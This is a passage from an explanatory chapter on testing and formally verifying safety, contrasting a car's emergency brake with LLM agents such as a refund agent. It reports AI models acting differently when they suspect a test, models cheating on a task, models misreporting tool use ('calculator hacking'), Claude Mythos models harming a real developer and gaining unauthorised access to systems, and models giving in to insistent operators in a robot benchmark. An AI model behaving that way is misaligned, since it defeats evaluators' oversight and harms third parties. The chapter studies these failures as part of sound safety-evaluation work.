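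A search for misleading text can reveal a weakness, but finding nothing is poor evidence of safety, because an attacker may search longer or differently. The results also go out of date when the model changes. Lee and colleagues gave the same 200 edited prompts to five language models. Each model failed severely on 107 to 114 of them, but often on different ones. The correlation between any two models' scores was between 0.04 and 0.19. Lee and colleagues describe such scores as a measure of vulnerability under pressure, which doesn't indicate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

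Testers can set limits on the agent's actions more easily than on the text it reads. If the payment tool itself checks for approvals, as the previous section suggested, testers can replace the language model with a program that proposes arbitrary payments and see whether the tool ever accepts a forbidden one. This is fault injection on inputs with known types and ranges, so the methods used for the brake apply. The test doesn't detect harm that the agent can do with permitted calls, such as sending a misleading email or paying a fraudster €90.

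## Can a simulation stand in for deployment?

Most of the tests described so far run in a simulation. Falsification uses a simulated car, and language models usually play the customers in agent benchmarks. Their results are evidence about real use only to the extent that the simulation resembles it. Engineers of physical systems therefore replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages and check the simulator's predictions against measurements. Both practices have counterparts for agents, but checking the simulator is harder when it has to imitate a person.

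### From a model to a real car

Engineers first test the emergency brake without any real parts. In model-in-the-loop testing, the controller is still a diagram or a set of equations, and it controls a simulated car. In software-in-the-loop testing, the finished code replaces the diagram but runs on an ordinary computer. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on the control unit that will go into the car, while another computer simulates the car's motion and produces the electrical signals its sensors would send. That computer has to keep up with real time because the control unit runs at its normal speed. Engineers then test the car on a track and later on public roads.

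| Stage | Real parts | Simulated parts | A fault that could first appear here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | None | Controller, car, road | The controller assumes a dry road, so it starts braking at 33 m when a wet road requires 48 m |
| Software in the loop | Code | Control unit, car, road | The code rounds speed down to a whole number of metres per second |
| Hardware in the loop | Code, control unit | Car, road | Other messages on the car's data network delay the brake command by 0.2 s |
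| Test track | Code, control unit, car, road | The obstacle, usually a foam dummy | Hot brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² |

At 20.9 m/s, the car has to start braking 35.6 m from the obstacle. Because of the rounding error, the code calculates with 20 m/s and starts braking at 33 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h. The diagram does its arithmetic without rounding, so no number of model-in-the-loop tests would reveal this fault.

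Engineers run the same scenarios at each stage and compare the traces. If the brake passes a scenario as a diagram but fails it as code, the fault is almost certainly in the code, because nothing else changed. A team that goes straight from the diagram to the track may see the same collision, but the fault could then be in the code, the control unit, the network, the brakes or the tyres. The team has also paid for a track and a driver to find a fault it could have found overnight on a desktop computer.

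Testing a controller in stages relies on it making the same decisions at every stage, apart from small differences in rounding and timing. A brake controller reacts to a reading of 33 m in the same way whether the reading comes from a radar or a simulator. A pass at an early stage therefore remains useful evidence at later ones.

### Checking the simulator against measurements

A simulator needs its own validation. Engineers drive a real car on a track, record its speed, brake commands and road friction, feed the same values into the simulator, and compare the two traces. Suppose they do this for twenty stops from 20 m/s, and the simulated stopping distance is always within 1.1 m of the measured one. A simulated run with a robustness value of +1.5 would then probably pass on a real road, but one with a value of +0.8 might not.

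Engineers have to keep the track stops they use to test the simulator separate from the ones they used to tune it. Otherwise, agreement between the simulator and the track is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. They also check parts of the simulator individually, because errors can cancel out. If the simulated tyres grip too well and the simulated brakes respond too slowly, the stopping distance may be right at 20 m/s and wrong at 30 m/s. The evidence covers only conditions like those on the track, so stops on dry asphalt don't support predictions on ice.

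A digital twin is a simulation of one particular machine, continually updated with that machine's measurements. Unlike an ordinary simulator of a car model, a car's twin represents an individual car, including its worn brake pads. If recent stops show that the car now slows at 7.5 m/s² on a dry road, the twin raises its required distance at 20 m/s from 33 m to about 35 m. Operators of aircraft engines and wind turbines use twins to decide when to replace parts.

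### What replaces the physics for an agent

An LLM agent's environment consists of software and people. Some of the software can be simulated exactly, unlike a car. A shop can copy its order database, run its own code on the copy, and get the same results the original would give. But it can't copy the bank's systems, the courier's website or its customers.

The simplest substitute for a tool is a mock with prepared replies. Mocks are fast and safe, but they contain only the behaviour somebody thought of. If a mocked payment service confirms every refund immediately, tests that use it won't show what the agent does when a confirmation is late.

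*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys a more flexible substitute, the text world model. Given a situation and an action, it predicts in text what the agent would see next, such as a web page, the output of a command or a customer's reply. Some text world models are language models that write the prediction themselves, and others are programs that a language model wrote beforehand. A program gives the same result every time and enforces its own rules, so a payment of €180 from a simulated account holding €100 will always fail. A language model can respond to actions that nobody has programmed, but free text does little to keep its replies consistent, so it might describe a parcel as delivered in one reply and as lost six replies later.

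Small errors also add up over a long run. Li and colleagues cite accuracies of about 99% per step for trained simulators of simple text worlds, such as a described house where an agent does chores. If errors were independent, a simulator that accurate would have about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 steps. The car simulator's errors accumulate too, but a slightly wrong tyre model usually leaves the car slightly out of place, whereas one wrong reply about an approval can change the rest of the run.

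In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit for simulating customers, each with a profile, a goal and some background knowledge. The researchers tried it on a shopping agent with 13 tools, including ones to return an item and cancel an order, and on an agent that helps students with online exams. The simulated customers can chat, click through the real website and use mocked tools of their own. For example, a simulated student who tries to reschedule an exam may get an error because the exam starts within the hour, which gives the student a realistic complaint.

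Testers can also replay recorded conversations, which preserve what real customers did, including their typing errors and changes of mind. But a recording can't respond to what the new agent says. If the old agent asked a customer for an order number and the new one asks for a photo of the damage, the recorded order number no longer makes sense as a reply. The tester then has to stop the replay or let a simulated customer take over.

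### How faithful are simulated customers?

Two studies compared simulated customers with people on tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the previous section. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in the retail tasks. When language models played the customer instead, the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the model. That is more than twice the initial lead of the best agent design in Xu and colleagues' experiment. A developer who changes the simulated customer between two tests could therefore mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the agent.

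Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. No single correction can fix errors in both directions, and they may partly cancel out in an average, as the errors in the tyres and brakes did. Simulated customers matched real ones least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a shop with many such customers would learn least from the simulation about how well the agent serves them.

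*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models simulating users with 451 people, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent. The models behaved more uniformly than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often gave the agent higher ratings afterwards than the people did.

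These differences matter for safety as well as for success rates. If a simulated customer gives the order number, amount and reason in the first message, the test can't show whether the agent would pay before it has them. Nor can it show whether the agent would give in to a fourth demand if the customer accepts the first refusal. Telling the simulated customer to be difficult can help, but the tester then has to know how difficult real customers are.

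Measuring realism without real customers is also hard. In *VISTA*, a language model checks whether each simulated message fits the profile, goal and knowledge in the simulator's instructions. Lu and colleagues argue that these instructions are realistic because they come from real conversations or from experts in the field. That is reasonable, but a simulated customer can follow the instructions exactly and still be much more patient than the person they describe.

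Simulated customers are still useful for finding faults, because any fault they expose in the agent is real. They are a weak basis for predicting how often the agent will fail in use, so *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using people to check any claim about real users.

### OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations

Researchers can validate a deployment simulator as they would a car simulator, by comparing its predictions with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

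The researchers randomly sample messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing personal details, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for previously unknown kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model with fixed instructions counts 20 known kinds, ranging from forbidden sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader examines its real conversations, and the researchers compare the rate they find with the forecast.

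The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, programmers who use the models through other software, and conversations with attached files. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively. It fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but they relied on an update to the method made after that model's release.

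The first comparison was with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only forbidden content, so the comparison does too. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, against 54% for the existing tests. Across all behaviours that changed this much, not only forbidden content, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the existing tests gave almost no information about the direction of change. They may still serve their main purpose of showing how a model responds to unusually difficult requests.

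The second comparison was with a forecast that needs no simulation and assumes every rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The table shows the number of GPT-5.4's behaviours for which the simulation gave the more accurate rate.

| Simulation compared with | All behaviours | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
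| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Overall, the simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than its predecessor's rates did. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that it would, but their accuracy score did not support it (p = 0.66). They explain that many of the rates hardly changed between the two models, so "no change" was a good guess, and that the simulation's bias did the most harm where little had changed. However, the simulation did best where a warning of change would have been useful, which a forecast of no change can't provide.

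Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast does well on this measure if it distinguishes common behaviours from rare ones, and the previous model's rates already contain much of that information.

The simulation's largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking is also the method's best success at discovery. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit of a simulated release of that model found it.

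To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment. Engineers make the same check when they feed measurements from the track into a car simulator. The team found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The difference between old and new user messages mattered less than the team had expected.

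The team suspects that the forecast errors arose mainly because the software that generated the replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. If so, the next set of forecasts should be noticeably better, which is easy to check. Tool use is a more lasting problem, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and an unreleased model can't safely make them on live systems.

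Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with its coding agent. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only access to network services. Another language model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated sessions also had rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, which is better evidence because the judge may have missed differences between the sessions.

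The method has limits that better engineering won't remove. It predicts one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how users react to a new model. It assumes that next month's users will ask for roughly what last month's did, which is doubtful when a model gains a new ability. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations, and got the direction of change right 63.9% of the time.

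Before replacing its agent's model, the shop could replay last month's complaints and check the first payment or request for approval that the new model proposes in each. A shop launching its first agent has no past complaints to an agent to replay. It could start from complaints that its human staff handled, but people may write differently to a machine.

### From answering questions to controlling a robot

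OpenAI's forecasts compare a simulation with the real system it imitates. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examines tests much further from real use, such as a developer questioning a model in a chat window before connecting it to a robot. In each of the benchmark's eleven laboratory and household tasks, an operator gives the robot an innocent instruction that would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one task, the instruction is to put anything that needs to stay cold into the fridge, but one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for chemicals. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person. If the model declines, the operator insists up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard.

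Each task exists in six settings, and in all of them the model receives the information that reveals the hazard. Alt ran 11,480 episodes with six models that can process images. In about a third of these episodes, the hazard was present and there was no safe way to carry out the instruction. The rates below, calculated from Alt's counts, are for those episodes.

| Setting | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
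| The model reads a description and says what a robot should do | 14% |
| The same, but the model is told that it is the robot | 13% |
| An image replaces the description | 24% |
| The model answers with a complete plan of robot commands | 32% |
| The model gives one command at a time and reads the results as text | 38% |
| The model controls a simulated robot arm and sees camera images | 47% |

The overall rise appeared in all eleven tasks, so a few unusual scenarios are unlikely to explain it. The size of each step is much less certain. With only eleven tasks, the step from description to image was the only one Alt could distinguish from chance. Rates in individual tasks also went up and down from step to step. In the task about lighting a candle near a curtain, models acted unsafely in 57 of 60 episodes with an image but only 14 of 60 when they gave commands one at a time.

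The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no trend.

In chat, DeepSeek's model was as safe as the GPT models. A developer who tested all three only in chat would have had no reason to prefer one, and would have discovered the difference only when a model was controlling the robot. The chat test was roughly accurate for the closed models, but nobody could have known this without testing them in the other settings.

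A team that skips the software stage when testing a brake loses time and money, but the later stages will probably still reveal the fault. The team also loses the ability to tell which change caused the fault. *SayDo* restores some of that ability by changing mostly one thing at a time. But the brake's stages work because the controller's decisions stay the same while its surroundings become more real. Three of the six models made different decisions when the form of the question changed. For those models, a pass in chat was no evidence of how the robot would behave, and more testing in chat could not have replaced the missing stages.

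Some models failed to notice the hazard in a camera image, but in 73% of the unsafe episodes the model pointed it out before acting. The share was 90% when the model gave a single answer and 55% when it gave commands one at a time, although Alt's classifier had less of the model's output to read in the second case. Models also gave way to an insistent operator about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. Asking the refund agent whether it would pay €180 on an approval for €120 is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with the payment tool and a customer who keeps insisting.

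*SayDo* stops before the last stage because its robot arm is simulated. It also used different methods to reach its verdicts, with a program reading the simulator's state and a language model judging the written answers. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because the language model agreed with Alt on 48 of 50 answers and wrongly marked the other two as unsafe.

### Evaluation awareness

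A model may also behave differently because it recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. This recognition or suspicion is called evaluation awareness. A braking controller can't have it, because the controller receives a distance and a speed but no information about why anyone is measuring them.

Physical products have behaved differently in tests, but only because people programmed them to. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured exhaust on the road. An inspector with access to the software could have found the code responsible. A language model can behave differently in tests without such code, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test language models, and tests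 are often recognisable.

A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, and would include episodes in which the model raised the idea and dismissed it. AISI's own post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports weakening in several of the properties that make models easy to oversee.

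Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Its investigators examine the model's internal activity for signs that the model treats the situation as a test and that this influences a real choice. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 met the criterion in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

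Counting how often a model's output mentions being tested can miss most evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so the disclosures alone would suggest that awareness had fallen.

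### Does awareness change what models do?

A test remains valid if the model recognises it but still behaves as it would have otherwise. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more aware of evaluations than earlier models, but that this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) later tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line had a large effect on Fable 5.2, reducing its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

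The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Being told about a test is also different from suspecting one, and the model may have taken the line as a hint to behave well. Even so, the difference between the two versions suggests that evidence that being tested doesn't change one model's behaviour may not hold for the next. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes that model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to know how far to adjust the other results.

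A model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse, so it is not obvious whether believing it is in a simulation improves or worsens a model's behaviour. During a security test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test, and described the people involved as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real. Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person, but it continued in every run they observed. Its claim that the people were part of an exercise therefore looks more like an excuse for its harmful actions than the cause of them.

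Awareness may have had the opposite effect on Opus 5.5, a newer model that behaved better than earlier Claude models in these experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more suspicion of being tested, which generally led models to hold back. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether awareness or better training explains the improvement in newer models. AISI left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of some of the results because it recognised the simulation too often for AISI to trust its results.

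Testers can also mistakenly tell a model that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. After its own incident, AISI's team recommended that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test. A model that pays €180 without approval has shown that it can do so, but one that asks for approval may be asking only because it knows it is being tested.

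### Making tests harder to recognise

Standard tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each type of standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

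Replaying conversations works because they are real, but it can test only situations that have already occurred. To test situations that developers hope will never occur, testers have to invent scenarios, often by having one language model play the user and all the tools. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make such scenarios more convincing. The simulating model drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the model under test criticises them, and the version that looks most like real use goes into the scenario. To measure the effect, they showed the tested model a scenario next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the scenario 50% of the time.

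| Model | Scenario chosen as more realistic, standard method | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The revisions helped with every model, but the stronger models still recognised nearly all the scenarios. In a separate set of coding scenarios, placing the model inside a real coding tool, with its usual instructions and tool descriptions, raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21% but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%.

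More realistic scenarios, which were longer, more gradual and less blatant, also changed what the tests found. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour, because much of what it had done in the standard scenarios was drastic action in extreme situations, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The standard method had apparently missed weaknesses that Sonnet 4.6 shows in ordinary work and exaggerated how worrying GPT-5.5's behaviour there would be. Part of the change may have come from the revised scenarios keeping less closely to what the testers had set out to examine, especially with GPT-5.5.

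An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why realism is so hard to achieve. It distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as a tool reply that looks fake, from awareness that comes from the task. The researchers built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran two kinds of task in it. On ordinary tasks taken from their colleagues' work, the best model they tested told simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still recognised the test, and they did so because of the task, since the environment was the same.

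Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of awareness may be unavoidable, because developers don't yet give models many of the high-stakes tasks they want to test. It may do no harm if the same tasks occur in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious of them in deployment. Alt found a partial remedy while designing *SayDo*. Early versions presented the hazard immediately, and models often suspected a test, so each hazardous task now follows one or two harmless tasks from the same working day.

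The refund agent is easier to test realistically than most agents. Refunds are its everyday work, so the shop can use its records and a copy of its database to build a test session that looks much like a real one. A forged approval for €900 would still stand out if the agent met fraud only in tests. A shop that has already caught people planting forged approvals can reuse the originals in tests, among the ordinary complaints they arrived with.

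## What can be proved?

Tests and simulations examine one run at a time, so they miss any failure that those runs don't trigger. A proof covers every run that a mathematical model allows, including runs nobody would think to test. A proof for the emergency brake takes a few lines. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, but engineers can prove useful facts about the software around one.

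### A model with motion and switches

A hybrid model describes both the car's continuous motion and its software's switches between modes. It extends the timed automaton from the section on deriving tests, which had only clocks, by giving each state equations for how the car moves. Here is a simple version for the brake, with g for the gap to the obstacle and v for the speed.

| Mode | Motion | The mode ends when |
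|---|---|---|
| Driving | g shrinks at the rate v, and v stays the same | The controller decides to brake |
| Braking | g shrinks at the rate v, and v falls at the rate b | v reaches zero |
| Stopped | Nothing changes | Never |

Reachability analysis computes all the states that such a model can reach from a set of starting states. A tool moves the whole set forward by a short time, encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box, and repeats. If none of these shapes overlaps the unsafe region, the requirement holds for every run that begins in the starting set, up to the end of the time period the computation covers.

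Suppose the car starts braking at 19 to 20 m/s, with a gap of 43 to 44 m and a constant deceleration of 5 to 6 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance from the gap leaves 43 − 40 = 3 m in the worst case and about 44 − 30 = 14 m in the best, so all runs keep the required 2 m. Because the boxes are slightly larger than the true sets, a tool might report a final gap of 2.4 to 15 m, which still proves the car safe. If it reports 1.5 to 16 m, the result is "unknown", because either the car is unsafe or the boxes are too loose.

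### The braking proof

While the car brakes, the gap changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −b. It follows that

d/dt (g − v²/(2b)) = −v − 2v·(−b)/(2b) = −v + v = 0.

The quantity g − v²/(2b) therefore stays constant until the car stops. At a speed of 20 m/s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², v²/(2b) is 40 m, so if the car starts braking 42 m from the obstacle, the quantity is 2 m. When the car has slowed to 10 m/s, it has covered 30 m. The gap is then 12 m and v²/(2b) is 10 m, so the difference is still 2 m. When the car stops, v is zero, so the gap itself is 2 m. The 48 m in the first section, for the same speed and deceleration, includes another 6 m that the car travels before the brakes respond.

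Engineers can put this argument into a standard form called a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions: it is zero or negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases during a run. No run can then get from a starting state to an unsafe one. For the brake, a suitable function is

B = 2 + v²/(2b) − g.

B is zero or negative if braking starts with at least v²/(2b) + 2 metres to go. It is positive whenever the gap is below 2 m, because v² is never negative. If the car's actual deceleration is a, then B changes at the rate v·(1 − a/b), which is zero when a equals b and negative when the car brakes harder. The certificate therefore covers every deceleration of at least b, even one that varies during the stop.

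A certificate has no time limit and can use symbols in place of specific parameter values, so the same proof covers a van and a sports car. Finding the function B is difficult. A reachability tool doesn't need B, but it has to repeat its computation when the parameter values change.

### What the proof assumes

The braking proof assumes, without proving, that the obstacle stays still, the sensor reports the true gap, and the brakes and road together deliver at least the deceleration b. Suppose engineers assume a dry road and a deceleration of 8 m/s², so the car can wait until it is 27 m from the obstacle to brake. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 41 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about deceleration is false on that road.

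The other assumptions can fail just as easily. If the sensor overstates the gap by 3 m, a car that should start braking 42 m from the obstacle starts at 39 m and hits it at about 11 km/h. A pedestrian who walks towards the car at 1.5 m/s covers 6 m during the four-second stop, which is three times the safety margin.

Engineers can replace a strong assumption with a weaker one, but the proof becomes harder. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car on a single lane never hits the car ahead, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it physically can at any moment. KeYmaera X is a program for proving statements about hybrid models. The controlled car checks its surroundings at irregular times, at most T seconds apart, and its braking power may vary within limits. After each check, it may choose any acceleration that still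 lets it stop in time if it starts braking at the next check. For example, suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, checks every 0.1 s and can brake at 5 m/s². It may hold its speed only if the gap is at least 42 m, because it travels 2 m before the next check and then needs 40 m to stop.

Prebet and colleagues also found a mismatch between the written description of their driving task and the simulator that came with it. In the description, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default settings it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore speed up when it "brakes", because its new target would be 15 m/s. The proof applied to the description, not to the supplied controllers, and checking the proof could not have revealed the mismatch.

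### Neural networks inside control loops

A neural network can replace a hand-written controller. Prebet and colleagues trained a network to choose between braking, coasting and accelerating. They then used another tool to search for states where a safe stop was still possible but the network chose an unsafe action. The search took 3.6 hours and showed that the network was unsafe. They report 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the simulator's default environment, including a crash that braking could have avoided.

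ARCH-COMP, the competition that also tests falsification tools, has a category for proving such facts. The 2026 round had four tools and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). It used the same benchmarks as the 2025 round (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). The table gives some of the 2026 results for CORA, a reachability tool from Munich.

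| Controlled system | Size of the network | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind another car | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows down | Proved in 3 s |
| Wheeled robot | 1 layer of 500 | Reach a target within 10 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Drone | 3 layers of 64 | Reach a target height and hold it, over 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9 networks, each with 5 layers of 20 | Stay out of the other aircraft's danger zone for 10 steps | Proved in 3 of 8 cases, violated in 5 |
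| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | Stay below a speed limit for 40 s | Unknown after 95 s |

Across all the benchmarks, CORA proved 14 of 23 requirements, found violations of 7 and left 2 undecided. It proved one of the 14 only with a smaller set of starting states. The other proofs also cover narrow ranges. In the car benchmark, the car's own starting speed is between 30.0 and 30.2 m/s, so a proof for ordinary driving would need many such runs or a much larger starting set.

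The tools lose precision as they compute what a network does to a set of inputs. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons both pass it on unchanged. Their difference is always zero, but a tool that tracks only each neuron's range computes a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Errors like this can grow from layer to layer and from one control step to the next. In the docking benchmark, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew until it was useless. More precise tools also track how neurons depend on each other, which takes more time.

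Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it, without reducing the number of neurons. One benchmark has two controllers of the same size for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of inputs at a time.

### Why this does not reach a large language model

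The docking controller has about 68,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, has about 8 billion, more than 100,000 times as many. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. They add that current methods do not yet work on the very large networks in many real applications.

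Size may be an easier obstacle to overcome than the need for a property to verify, which remains even with a faster verifier. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers on networks that aren't controlling a machine. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among its best performers. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the 2026 ARCH-COMP round, extends α,β-CROWN to control loops. Its developers say its network analysis can scale to very large networks on graphics processors.

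For the car benchmark, the property is that the distance must be at least 10 m plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. There is no such formula for "the reply does not mislead the customer". Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *SoK*, a review of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, which consists almost entirely of judging text. Professional fact-checkers follow a documented nine-stage routine. Kekatos and colleagues found that programs already match new claims to old ones and write justifications for verdicts, but without any stated criterion for a correct match or justification. A verifier therefore has nothing to check such a program against, even if its network is small.

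Some properties of a language model's output can be stated precisely, such as "no call to pay more than €100 without an approval record". Proving one would also require a model of the surroundings. The car benchmark provides equations for the motion of both cars, but nobody has equations for the shop's customers. A cautious alternative is to assume that customers, and anyone else who can write to the agent, might send any text. Engineers would then have to prove that no text could make the model propose a forbidden payment. Prompt injection suggests that some text could do so with current models, in which case a perfect verifier would return a counterexample.

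### Letting the model propose anything

Prebet and colleagues' braking proof suggests a way around the problem. The controller can pick any acceleration the car can produce, and each choice is checked before the car acts on it, so the proof doesn't depend on how the controller makes decisions. *Containment Verification* applies the same idea to agents by treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and proving that the software between the AI and the world enforces a given policy for every possible output. The policy can refer only to the actions, their arguments and the recorded state that cross this boundary, so it can forbid a payment but not a misleading sentence.

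The shop could prove its approval rule in this way. Suppose the payment tool itself checks for an approval before any payment above €100, as suggested earlier. It keeps a list of unused approvals and deletes the matching one when it pays. The claim to prove is

every payment above €100 has its own approval, for that order and amount.

The claim is true at the start, because no payments have been made. If it is true before a call, it is still true afterwards. A rejected call changes nothing, the claim doesn't cover payments of up to €100, and a larger payment uses up an approval that no earlier payment has used. The claim therefore holds after any number of calls, whatever the language model proposes. It plays the same role as the constant quantity in the braking proof.

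This proof also assumes that only the approval system can add to the list and that the agent has no other route to the payment service. The tool must find and delete an approval in one indivisible step, since otherwise two simultaneous calls could both use it. The payment service must carry out each instruction exactly once. Engineers can check these conditions by reading code and settings, which is much easier than predicting what a language model will write. Even when all the conditions hold, the proved rule still permits split refunds.

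### Workflows and plans

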